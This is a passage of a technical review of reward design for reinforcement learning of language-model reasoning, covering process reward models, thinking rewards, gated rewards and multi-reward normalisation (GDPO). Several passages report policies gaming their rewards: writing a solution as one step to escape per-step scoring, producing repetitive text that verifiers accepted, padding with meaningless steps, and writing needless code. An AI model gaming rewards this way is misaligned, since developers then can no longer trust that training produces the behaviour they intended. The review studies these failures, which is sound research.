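Cheng and colleagues encountered another failure when they used the average step reward of the other rollouts as the baseline for each step. When two solutions had the same total reward, this baseline penalized the one with more steps. The software recognized steps by blank lines, so the policy learned to write its whole solution without blank lines, as one very long step. The PRM could then no longer judge the steps separately. Calculating the baseline over tokens instead of steps solved this.

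Adding the verifier on a tenth of the problems kept training stable for as long as using the verifier alone did. But when the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. The cause was a group of long, repetitive responses that the verifier had marked as correct. The PRM missed the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. Within five updates, almost all of the policy's responses were repetitive. Withholding the reward from repetitive responses did not help much, because the policy began repeating the same content in different words.

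*ConsensusBench* (2026) proposes dividing the outcome into intermediate results that can be verified the same way as the final answer. This would remove the trained judge that policies exploit, but matched values failed on the price puzzles, which suggests that it would not always help.

### Comparing wrong answers only with each other

A PRM can also give a high score to a fluent solution that ends in a wrong answer. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a model has to find the largest possible value of

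$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The model assumes that all four numbers are equal and gets 3/4, but the correct value is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Because each step follows smoothly from the last, the PRM gives the solution 0.736. Rewarding that score directly would make such solutions more common.

Their method, PROGRS, first turns the step scores into one score per solution. It divides the solution into groups of three steps and reduces a group's score if the PRM's confidence fluctuates. If the three scores have mean m and standard deviation σ, the group gets

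$$0.6\, m\, e^{-2\sigma/m} + 0.4\, m$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.63, but the formula reduces this to about 0.37. If all three scores were 0.63, the formula would leave the mean unchanged. The solution's score, S, is the average over all the groups.

PROGRS then centres the scores of the wrong answers. For each problem, it subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions from each of them, while right solutions keep their full scores. The advantage of rollout i is

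$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde S_i, \qquad \tilde S_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where λ sets the weight of the PRM. In the example, the wrong solutions to the problem averaged 0.643, so the fluent one gets a bonus of only 0.093. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, the outcome advantages are zero, but the policy can still learn from the ranking of the wrong solutions.

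Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B using PROGRS with eight rollouts per problem and averaged the results over ten seeds. The model scored 74.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and 59.0% on AMC 2023. DAPO, a version of GRPO, scored 69.7% and 52.0% with outcome rewards and 16 rollouts per problem. With eight rollouts, DAPO scored 68.4% and 48.8%, so the difference in rollouts does not explain the gain. On AIME 2025, however, DAPO with eight rollouts was slightly ahead of PROGRS, at 12.3% to 10.7%.

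The PRM is a more important difference between the runs. It has 7 billion parameters, almost five times as many as the policy, so the policy learned from a larger model's judgments. Running the PRM also takes compute, which the researchers acknowledge they do not fully count. The ten seeds may not have been separate training runs, since the paper refers in one place to variation across evaluation runs.

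When the policy also had 7 billion parameters, the results were mixed. On MATH-500, PROGRS with eight rollouts scored 81.5%, while the better of the two outcome-only baselines scored 77.3%. That baseline beat PROGRS on AMC 2023, by 66.0% to 57.0%, and was slightly ahead on both AIME sets.

### Does centring only reduce noise?

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring makes updates less noisy without changing their average. They rely on a standard identity about the gradient ∇log π(o), the direction to move the policy's weights to make a rollout o more probable. This gradient averages to zero over all the rollouts the policy might produce, because their probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting the same number from every reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

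But PROGRS subtracts only from the rewards of wrong answers, and the identity does not hold for them alone. Their contribution to the average is

$$\sum_{o\ \text{wrong}} \pi(o)\,\nabla \log \pi(o) = \sum_{o\ \text{wrong}} \nabla \pi(o) = \nabla P(\text{wrong})$$

This is the direction that increases the chance of a wrong answer. Subtracting a positive multiple of it pushes the policy towards right answers.

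For example, suppose a policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and its chance of being right is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), currently 0.25. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one, so the average over all answers is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0. The wrong answers alone contribute −0.1875. The paper reports an average PRM score of 0.558 for wrong answers, so uncentred scores for them would contribute 0.558 × (−0.1875), or about −0.105, before multiplying by λ. This contribution lowers θ and makes wrong answers more likely, an effect that centring the scores removes.

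Centring changes what the policy learns. On average, a right answer gets its PRM score as a bonus and a wrong answer gets no bonus, so part of the bonus works like a larger outcome reward. This could explain some of the gain even if the PRM's scores contained no useful information about individual steps.

The paper's other experiments fit this explanation. Subtracting the whole group's average from every score keeps the direction of the average update and reduces noise. With four rollouts per problem, this version reached 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS. If less noise were the main benefit, the two results should have been closer. On AMC 2023 they were about equal, at 50.8% and 50.3%. With eight rollouts and no centring, accuracy on MATH-500 was 67.8%, slightly below DAPO's 68.4%.

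Some evidence also suggests that the content of the scores matters. Removing the penalty for fluctuating scores lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.9% to 71.8%. A better test would give every right answer the same bonus, equal to the average PRM score, and give wrong answers no bonus. If PROGRS did better than that version, the difference would be due to how the scores rank solutions.

### Comparisons at equal cost

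A method can look better after the same number of updates and still be a poor use of compute. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured this in 1,668 training runs on six small models, with most of the main comparisons fixed in advance. They computed step rewards without a trained PRM, by cutting each solution at five points and having the policy finish it up to four times from each point. Each segment's credit was the change in the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

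On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reward was 1.5 points ahead of outcome rewards after the same number of updates. But with four continuations from each point, the continuations made up 91% of the generated tokens. For the same number of tokens, training with outcome rewards allowed 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. Generating a token takes less processor time than training on one, so at equal training time the gap shrank to 7.8 points. With one continuation from each point, the gap was 2.2 points.

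Training on the continuations instead of discarding them raised the step reward's accuracy by 7.7 points at equal tokens, but none of the four versions tested beat outcome rewards with the same training time. The step reward also scored 8 to 10 points lower than outcome rewards at equal tokens on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In 43 runs on Qwen2.5-7B, no setting of the step reward beat the average gain from outcome rewards, although this part of the study was less controlled.

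One of the experiments also shows that step rewards can fail without a faulty PRM if the updates follow them too strongly. Singh and colleagues gave the step reward a high weight and compared the direction of its updates with a separate estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. The two directions remained almost identical throughout training, yet accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy's choices became more random, and it drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as in runs with a low weight.

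A simple predictor selected problems that the policy had about an even chance of solving. This brought small gains for the same number of tokens, 1.7 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of these results, so part of an apparent gain can come from a badly tuned baseline. The same concern applies to PROGRS, whose centring strengthens the push towards right answers.

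Prompt selection also makes it harder to interpret the results of AttnRL, the method in *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). AttnRL samples continuations from early steps that later parts of the solution attend to strongly, and trains on those continuations. On six mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 57.2% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 68.7% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 55.0% and 66.3% for GRPO. But AttnRL also filters out easy problems and fills each batch with rollouts that have nonzero advantages. TreeRL, an earlier method that assigns credit to steps in the same way but lacks these additions, averaged 66.9% with the larger model, only 0.6 points above GRPO.

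Other methods avoid continuations. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates each token's contribution to the reward from a single forward and backward pass through a model. With a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, this method beat the outcome reward by 4.9% on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark.

The next table shows how the main designs compare with outcome rewards. The differences are in percentage points.

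| Design | Policy size | Held equal | Difference from outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip and Delta | 1.5B and 7B | Training data and settings | −0.4 to +0.9 on MATH (greedy) |
| PURE, with verifier on 10% | 1.5B and 7B | Training steps | +2.7 to +5.0 on average |
| PROGRS | 1.5B | Rollouts per problem | +6.5 on MATH-500, +10.3 on AMC 2023 |
| Four continuations per point | 1.5B | Updates | +1.5 on MATH |
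| Four continuations per point | 1.5B | Training time | −7.8 on MATH |

PURE and PROGRS have the strongest results here, but only in comparisons at equal numbers of training steps or rollouts. The same is true of two designs described earlier, PRIME at 7 billion parameters and prover advantages at 2 and 9 billion. None of these comparisons includes all the resources needed to build and run the reward model. Those extra resources may be acceptable, since a trained PRM only has to read each solution, whereas Singh and colleagues' method wrote up to 20 continuations for each one. A developer who already has a good PRM could therefore benefit overall, at least with a small policy on mathematics problems.

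Solution length could also affect how step rewards compare with outcome rewards. In theory, the advantage of step information grows with the number of steps, but Singh and colleagues' main runs limited solutions to 380 tokens. When they allowed 768 tokens, the step reward trailed by 6.6 points at equal tokens instead of 14.3. Modern reasoning traces can be many thousands of tokens long. At that length, an outcome reward gives much less guidance per token, but sampling continuations also takes more compute.

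## Scoring the whole reasoning trace

Scoring each step requires a rule for where one step ends and the next begins. Such rules break down easily, as when a policy trained with PURE stopped writing blank lines. Liu and colleagues' survey describes alternatives: some PRMs score every token, some merge neighbouring steps, and some cut the text according to the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the gated reward, found that cutting at blank lines often splits a single formula or thought, because models also use blank lines for layout. They got better boundaries by looking for words that usually open a new step, such as "so" and "but". However, these words vary by model. "Therefore" is common in traces from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families but rarer in those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which often open a step with "need".

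In a long trace, a model may also try a method, abandon it, start a second one, return to the first and finally combine the two. An abandoned false start may not harm the solution. Three sound checks of the same result may each deserve a high score as a step, even though two were unnecessary. A scorer has to read the whole trace to judge either case.

*SophiaVL-R1* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason: policies exploit step scores by repeating valid steps or inserting meaningless ones. With a thinking reward, extra steps do not add up to a larger total.

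### A thinking reward with a trust weight

SophiaVL-R1 is a model that reasons about images as well as text. To build its scorer, Fan, Feng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO. They kept 470,331 of the responses it wrote along the way, so the collection contained the kinds of bad reasoning that such training produces. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family then scored each trace from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its instructions were to judge the reasoning and not the final answer, using five criteria:

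- whether each step follows from the one before
- whether the methods and facts are right
- whether there are flaws or unsupported assumptions
- whether the trace stays in one language
- whether it avoids repetition

After removing noisy examples and balancing the number of examples in each score range, the researchers had 156,703 traces. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to output the score from the question and the trace.

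One of their examples asks for y in a parallelogram where two opposite sides have lengths 3y − 8 and 10, so the answer is 6. One response set 3y − 8 equal to 59, which is an angle in the figure, got 22.33, and picked 6 as the closest option. It received a thinking score of 0.2, while a response with the correct derivation received 0.9. The scorer does not always separate good reasoning from bad this clearly. In a problem about stacked triangles, a response that first concluded the angle was 150° and then reached the correct 75° through muddled arithmetic still scored 0.7.

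The reward for rollout i adds its outcome reward O_i to its thinking score S_i, multiplied by three factors:

$$R_i = O_i + w\,a\,e^{-k/T}\,S_i$$

The constant a is 0.3. The decay factor depends on the current training step k and the total number of steps T, which was 1,500, so it falls from 1 to about 0.37. The trust weight w compares the mean thinking score of the right answers in a group, m_right, with that of the wrong ones, m_wrong:

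$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_{\text{right}} \ge m_{\text{wrong}} \\ e^{\,m_{\text{right}} - m_{\text{wrong}}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three of the eight rollouts in a group are right, with thinking scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the other five are wrong, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The means are 0.5 and 0.8, so the trust weight is e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. At the start of training, the wrong rollout with a score of 0.9 gets 0.74 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.20, compared with 0.27 if the trust weight were 1. By the end of training, the decay has reduced the 0.20 to 0.07. Fan, Feng and colleagues report the same trust weight for a real group, in which a response with a clear arithmetic error had scored 0.7.

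The trust weight is a mild correction because it cannot fall below 0.37, even if the scorer gives every wrong answer 1 and every right answer 0. It scales all the thinking scores in a group equally, so it can't correct a bad ranking. It also relies on the assumption that right answers come with better reasoning. If the wrong rollouts reasoned well and made a mistake at the end, while the right ones guessed, the weight reduces accurate scores.

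Both safeguards, the trust weight and the decay, fail in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels them in these groups, just as it cancels the weight in a gated reward. The thinking scores alone determine the advantages, at full strength, until the end of training.

### What each part contributed

Fan, Feng and colleagues trained several versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives their accuracy (%) on four benchmarks. MathVista and MathVerse test mathematics with images, MMMU has questions from many academic subjects, and MMBench tests general understanding of images.

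| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 44.0 | 58.7 | 83.3 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 83.4 |
| Thinking reward, no trust weight or decay | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 82.6 |
| Thinking reward with decay | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| Full method, untrained scorer | 68.4 | 47.9 | 57.0 | 84.0 |
| Full method | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 85.4 |

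On MathVista, adding the thinking reward alone erased the model's entire gain from GRPO. The decay, a schedule for relying on the scorer less, accounted for 2.8 of the 3.9 points recovered, and the trust weight added the other 1.1. An untrained 3-billion-parameter scorer did worse than the trained one on all four benchmarks, so the labels from the 72-billion-parameter model helped too.

The full method beat plain GRPO on all seven benchmarks, so a lucky result on any one of them is less of a concern. But the researchers report only one training run for each version, and the margins are small. MathVista has 1,000 problems, so the 1.4-point lead is 14 problems. Replacing the exponential decay with a linear one lowered the MathVista score to 70.2. Basing the trust weight on how much three scores of the same response varied lowered it to 69.1, which is below plain GRPO. Changing a design detail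 can therefore shift the score by as much as the method's whole advantage.

Fan, Feng and colleagues also compare SophiaVL-R1 with a model that uses VisualPRM, a PRM for images and text. SophiaVL-R1 scores 18.1 points higher on MathVerse, which they take as a sign that their method may provide a better reward than a PRM. The comparison is not controlled, because the VisualPRM result comes from a different base model, InternVL2.5-8B. SophiaVL-R1's base model scored 44.0 on MathVerse before this training, already 13.3 points above the VisualPRM result of 30.7. A fair test would require training the same base model with each scorer.

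The scorer is weak outside its own training data. On VLRewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses, its overall accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 43.1% for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model and about 50% for random choice. On the reasoning part, it reached 54.4%. The decay may have helped so much because it protected training from the scorer's frequent mistakes.

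### Turning a trace into a graph

Zhang and colleagues took more trouble over what a good trace is. They define quality by four criteria, obtained by asking about efficiency and effectiveness at two levels, the structure of the trace and its individual steps:

| | Efficiency | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure** | No needless branches, restarts or rechecks | A coherent line of reasoning that stays on the problem |
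| **Individual steps** | No repetition, hedging or filler | Valid, justified and consistent steps |

To assess structure, they convert each trace into a graph. A language model goes through the steps in order and identifies which earlier steps each one builds on. A step can continue the previous one, start a branch from an older step, or merge several branches. To keep the prompt short, it lists only the steps on the current line of reasoning and the end points of other branches as candidates. They then collapse each run of steps without a branch into one node.

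In one example, a model has to invert the function f(x) = ½x² ln x − ¼x² for x > 1. The trace starts with the observation that ordinary algebra will not isolate x. One branch uses the positive derivative, x ln x, to show that an inverse exists. Another substitutes u = ln x, which leads to a solution in terms of the Lambert W function. Further branches check that solution with numbers. One check fails because of an earlier mistake, and a later one recovers x = 2. Scoring each line in turn would reveal little about whether all this checking was worthwhile.

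The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, then compares two traces for the same problem. For the structural criteria, it reads a one-sentence summary of each node, labelled with the node's place in the graph. For the criteria about steps, it reads the full text of the steps that lead to the final answer and ignores side branches. It compares the traces on each of the four criteria separately and then gives an overall preference. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison three times in each order and kept only pairs with a consistent winner.

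The traces came from Qwen3, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models with between 1.7 and 120 billion parameters. The researchers discarded every trace with a wrong answer. In early trials that included wrong answers, the judge had to make awkward choices, such as between a careful trace with one small error and an illogical one that happened to reach the right answer. The remaining traces gave 103,000 training pairs, and the judging cost about $5,000.

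An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from these pairs to score each trace. If two traces have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), so a lead of 2 corresponds to 88%. The scorer takes only the plain trace as input and the graphs are needed only to make the labels, so scoring takes little compute during training.

The graphs mainly helped the judge decide close cases. When DeepSeek-V3.2 compared the 1,497 test pairs without them, it declared 232 ties and agreed with the graph-based label on 93% of the rest.

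### Gains from the thinking reward

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with their gated reward, giving the thinking score a weight of 0.2. They compared this reward with a verifier alone and with the same gated formula using scores from ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a PRM made for long traces. The table shows average accuracy (%) over five science and general reasoning benchmarks (STEM) and five mathematics benchmarks.

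| Model | Benchmarks | Before training | Verifier only | Gated PRM | Gated thinking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | STEM | 10.4 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| | Mathematics | 14.6 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | STEM | 20.3 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| | Mathematics | 34.5 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | STEM | 22.2 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 31.8 |
| | Mathematics | 16.3 | 20.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |

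The thinking reward beat the verifier in 29 of 30 model-benchmark comparisons. These come from only three pairs of training runs, so they are far from independent, but the direction is very consistent. The gains over the gated PRM are smaller, between 1.0 and 2.4 points. That comparison is the better test of scoring whole traces, because both policies were trained with a gated reward that could score correct answers differently. On the STEM benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 3.2 points over the verifier with the thinking reward and 2.2 points with the gated PRM alone.

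Raising the weight of the thinking score from 0.2 to 0.5 made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average, but at 0.8 the average fell to 43.8, slightly below the verifier's. At that weight, a correct answer with a very low thinking score earns only a little over 0.2, so training rewards accuracy much less strongly.

Training this model took 176 GPU-hours with the verifier, 196 with the thinking reward (11% more) and 208 with the gated PRM. These figures exclude making the labels and the roughly 20 hours needed to train the scorer. Still, the extra compute during training is modest compared with that needed to sample continuations from every step.

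Zhang and colleagues also used the scorer to select answers. Qwen3-8B generated 16 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, and the scorer picked one based only on the reasoning traces. Accuracy rose from 44.7% with a single solution to 64.0%, which is surprising because the scorer's training data included no traces labelled as wrong. On AIME 2025, with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B generating the solutions, the scorer raised accuracy from 80.0% to 86.7%, while ReasonFlux-PRM-7B reached 84.7%. The test has 30 problems, so the gap between the two scorers, averaged over five repetitions, is less than one problem.

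### Whether the reasoning itself improved

Higher accuracy doesn't establish that the traces became better, so Zhang and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3.2 to compare traces from the finished policies. Those from the policy trained with the thinking reward were rated better. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had also produced the scorer's training labels, using the same four criteria, so a policy trained to raise that scorer's scores should do well in this comparison. The result confirms that the policy learned what the reward encouraged, but much of the agreement comes from using the same model and criteria for both the labels and the comparison. Most of the accuracy results don't have this problem, because they come from rule-based checks of final answers.

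To check the labels, three human experts and three language models compared 400 of the labelled pairs. Excluding ties, the humans agreed with the labels in 90.0% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 93.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 89.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86.3%. So the labels are not peculiar to DeepSeek-V3.2. However, the pairs had already passed a filter that removed inconsistent judgments, which makes them easier than average. The check also covered only the labels used to train the scorer, and no humans compared the traces of the trained policies.

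The lack of a control for trace length is a more serious gap. Two of the four criteria are about efficiency, so the scorer probably favors short traces to some extent. A model that is failing at a competition problem often keeps restarting. If this makes wrong attempts longer, picking the shortest of 16 traces could produce part of the gain from 44.7% to 64.0%. In training, a simple bonus for short correct solutions might have some of the same benefits. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison. They also report no repeated training runs. They averaged the AIME results over 32 samples per problem, which reduces the noise in measuring each policy but not the variation between runs.

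*TRACE* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Its baseline policy is trained with rewards for accuracy and length, and a second policy gets the same rewards plus a score for the structure of the argument. The second policy gained substantially more, both on GSM8K, the source of its training problems, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. So at least one thinking reward has benefits that length doesn't fully explain. Instructions to the judge offer less protection. A scoring prompt in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) tells the judge not to reward verbosity by itself, which addresses padding but not a bias towards short traces.

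Another way to avoid depending on a judge's preferences is to test whether a trace is useful. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), the policy writes only the reasoning, and a second model, which does not change during training, turns it into a program or an answer. The thinking reward is the judge's score multiplied by how much the trace improves the second model's results, so a trace that the judge scores highly earns nothing if it doesn't help. On code and mathematics, training with this reward produced a better combined system than rewarding the final result alone. A weakness of this test is that a trace that simply states a memorized answer could be very useful to the second model.

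### Paying only for programs that work

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, applied a gated thinking reward to programming. Leaving aside a small reward for the correct format, a program earns

$$R = O + O \cdot S$$

where O is 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and S is the thinking score from 0 to 1. A working program therefore earns between 1 and 2. Divided by two, this is the same as the gated formula of Zhang and colleagues with a weight of 0.5.

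The scorer's training data came from a 32-billion-parameter model, which wrote reasoning traces for programming problems and then made an improved version and a deliberately damaged version of each. The damage included false facts, irrelevant detours, missing steps and reasoning that stopped too early. The scorer learned to rank the improved version above the original and the original above the damaged one. This method gives clean labels without a judge's scores, but the flaws are artificial.

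The 7-billion-parameter scorer correctly ranked 99.8% of the pairs in the mathematics part of RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, but only 58.3% of 187 pairs of naturally occurring traces for programming problems. GPT-4 Turbo also scored 58.3% on those pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Even so, the policy improved. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% on several programming benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on the outcome reward, and 57.4% with the thinking reward. The gain from 54.9% to 57.4% is 2.5 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 4.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, the pass rate rose from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems and from 15.1% to 20.8% on medium ones, but stayed at 9.7% on hard ones.

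With the same scorer, a mathematics model's average score rose from 48.0% to 51.5%. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 did not change, and it solved two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024.

The policy's responses to LiveCodeBench problems were about a quarter shorter than with the outcome reward, so it was evidently not increasing its thinking reward by writing more. But as with the scorer of Zhang and colleagues, part of the benefit may come from a preference for short traces, because the improved versions in the training data had redundant steps removed.

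Fan, Zhang and colleagues motivate the method by linking good reasoning to working code. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the reasoning behind 33,146 programs and found a highly significant but modest correlation. Programs with reasoning judged flawless passed 27% of the time, compared with 23% for those with reasoning judged flawed. Of the programs that passed, 62% had reasoning judged flawed. The p-value is tiny mostly because there were so many programs, and they were not independent because each problem had up to 50 of them.

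### What should a well-reasoned wrong answer earn?

The additive reward in SophiaVL-R1 and the two gated rewards differ most in how they treat a wrong answer with good reasoning. The next table compares the three rewards for four solutions, assuming a trust weight of 1 and leaving out format rewards.

| Solution | SophiaVL-R1, start of training | SophiaVL-R1, end of training | Zhang and colleagues | Posterior-GRPO |
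|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, thinking score 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.90 |
| Right, thinking score 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| Wrong, thinking score 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, thinking score 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

A gated reward gives a sound plan with a slip in the last line the same reward as nonsense. In the data from GPT-4o-mini, the judge considered the reasoning flawless in a third of the programs that failed. Fan, Zhang and colleagues point out that some programs fail only because of a missing import statement. Training with a gated reward makes the sound reasoning in such a program less probable, to the same degree as the bad reasoning in another failed program.

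A gated reward loses the most signal on hard problems, where often every rollout in a group is wrong. In those groups it gives no signal, while an additive reward still ranks the rollouts by their reasoning. Gating helps only on problems that the policy nearly always solves, where it can favor the better of two correct answers.

The case for the gate is that groups of wrong answers are also where a faulty scorer can do the most damage. No verifier signal corrects its errors there, and text that merely resembles good reasoning can be rewarded. Zhang and colleagues' scorer had not been trained on any wrong answers, which is another reason not to rely on it there. *StructReward* (2026), which rewards a policy for matching steps of a reference solution, similarly describes its gate as preventing partial matches from making up for a wrong answer.

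An experiment by Fan, Zhang and colleagues supports this caution. They tried a softer gate, which multiplied the thinking score by the share of tests passed instead of requiring the program to pass them all. Over the first 500 training steps, this did worse on LiveCodeBench than the strict gate. They attribute the result to the policy exploiting the thinking scores of faulty programs, which they consider unreliable.

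Removing the gate from their formula would give the thinking score the same weight as the outcome. A failed program with perfect reasoning would then earn as much as a working program with the worst reasoning, so the policy could produce good-looking traces instead of working programs. SophiaVL-R1 gives the thinking score a weight of 0.3, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one on questions with a single correct answer. The drop to 67.4% on MathVista shows that a smaller weight is not enough by itself, but the decay and the trust weight more than made up for that drop. None of these experiments compares SophiaVL-R1's full reward with a gated one on the same model, so they do not establish which is better.

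A gate also lets the policy exploit the extra reward whenever its answer is right. *Thyme* (2025) describes a model that writes code to examine images. A 72-billion-parameter model scored the policy's thinking process, and a separate reward encouraged code that runs. These extra rewards applied only to correct answers, but during training the policy still started to write unnecessary code, including simple additions and blocks of only comments.

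A gated reward can also favor a less accurate policy, as shown earlier, and a large extra reward makes this worse. In *StructReward*, a correct answer earns 0.25 with no matching steps and about 1.11 with a perfect match. A policy that is right 90% of the time but never matches any steps averages about 0.23 (0.9 × 0.25). A policy that is right only 30% of the time, but matches perfectly when it is right, averages about 0.33 (0.3 × 1.11), so training would favor it despite the gate.

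Some methods reward good reasoning behind a wrong answer without relying on a judge. *DRT* (2026) gives partial credit for individual steps by comparing them with a reference trace. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), which concerns questions about images, needs only the reference answer. It replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer and measures the probability the policy assigns to it after the trace. If a trace makes the right answer 70% likely but the policy samples a wrong one, the thinking reward is still 0.7.

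Using the policy's own answer instead would reward confidence, since a policy usually assigns a high probability to its answer after its own reasoning, whether or not the answer is correct. The method also rewards agreement between the quality of the trace and the quality of the answer, because otherwise a policy could reason toward one answer and give another.

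## Adding different rewards together

Developers seldom stop at rewarding correctness and reasoning quality. They may also reward a policy for using the required format, staying under a length limit or writing code that runs without errors. They usually combine such rewards in a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

GRPO then normalises this sum, which can change how much each reward counts.

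### What a weighted sum assumes

A weighted sum fixes the rate at which one quality can make up for another. Suppose a right answer gets 1, staying under the length limit adds 0.5, and a thinking score from 0 to 1 has a weight of 0.5. A short wrong answer with a perfect thinking score then gets the same total reward, 1, as a long right answer with a thinking score of 0. Raising the thinking score from 0.1 to 0.2 also adds as much reward as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, even if one improvement matters more.

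Gating drops part of this assumption, since good reasoning then receives no reward unless the answer is right. But a gated reward can still favor a less accurate policy, as shown earlier, and so can a sum in which correctness outweighs all the other rewards combined.

Weights are also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of each reward. If the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1, equal weights let correctness change the sum six times as much as format can. The weights don't reflect how hard each reward is to earn either, and a policy tends to improve fastest on the easiest one.

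### How GRPO loses information

Suppose each group has two rollouts, and each rollout scores 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. In group A, the rollouts score (0,0) and (1,0), so their totals are 0 and 1. In group B, they score (0,0) and (1,1), so their totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups. The better rollout in group B earned both rewards, but it gets no larger update than the better rollout in group A, which earned only one.

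Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately within the group and adding the results afterwards. If reward k has mean r̄ₖ and standard deviation σₖ in the group, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

In group A, correctness contributes −1 and +1, and format contributes nothing because both rollouts have the same format score. In group B, both rewards contribute, so the advantages are −2 and +2. GDPO then normalises the advantages again over the whole batch, which stops them from growing as developers add rewards. This step rescales both groups equally, so group B's advantages remain twice as large as group A's.

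GDPO does not recover every distinction lost by adding rewards together. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three rollouts have correctness scores of 1, 1 and 0 and format scores of 0, 0 and 1. All three totals are 1, so GRPO has no signal. The paper states that GDPO would have one, but with equal weights it has none either, because each format score is one minus the correctness score, so the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

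Separate normalisation also changes the trade-off between rewards. Dividing by σₖ gives more influence to a reward that nearly every rollout earns, or that hardly any does. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, and only one rollout, a right one, is badly formatted. With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.8 for format, the weighted sum is 1 for the badly formatted right answer and 0.8 for each wrong answer. Under GDPO, the badly formatted right answer gets 1 − 2.12 = −1.12 and each wrong answer gets −1 + 0.30 = −0.70. The update therefore discourages that right answer more than the wrong ones, even though its weighted sum is higher.

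### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. For tool calling, they trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. For mathematics, they trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with rewards for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives percentages.

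| Model and test | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool calling | Accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| | Correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
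| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME 2024 | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

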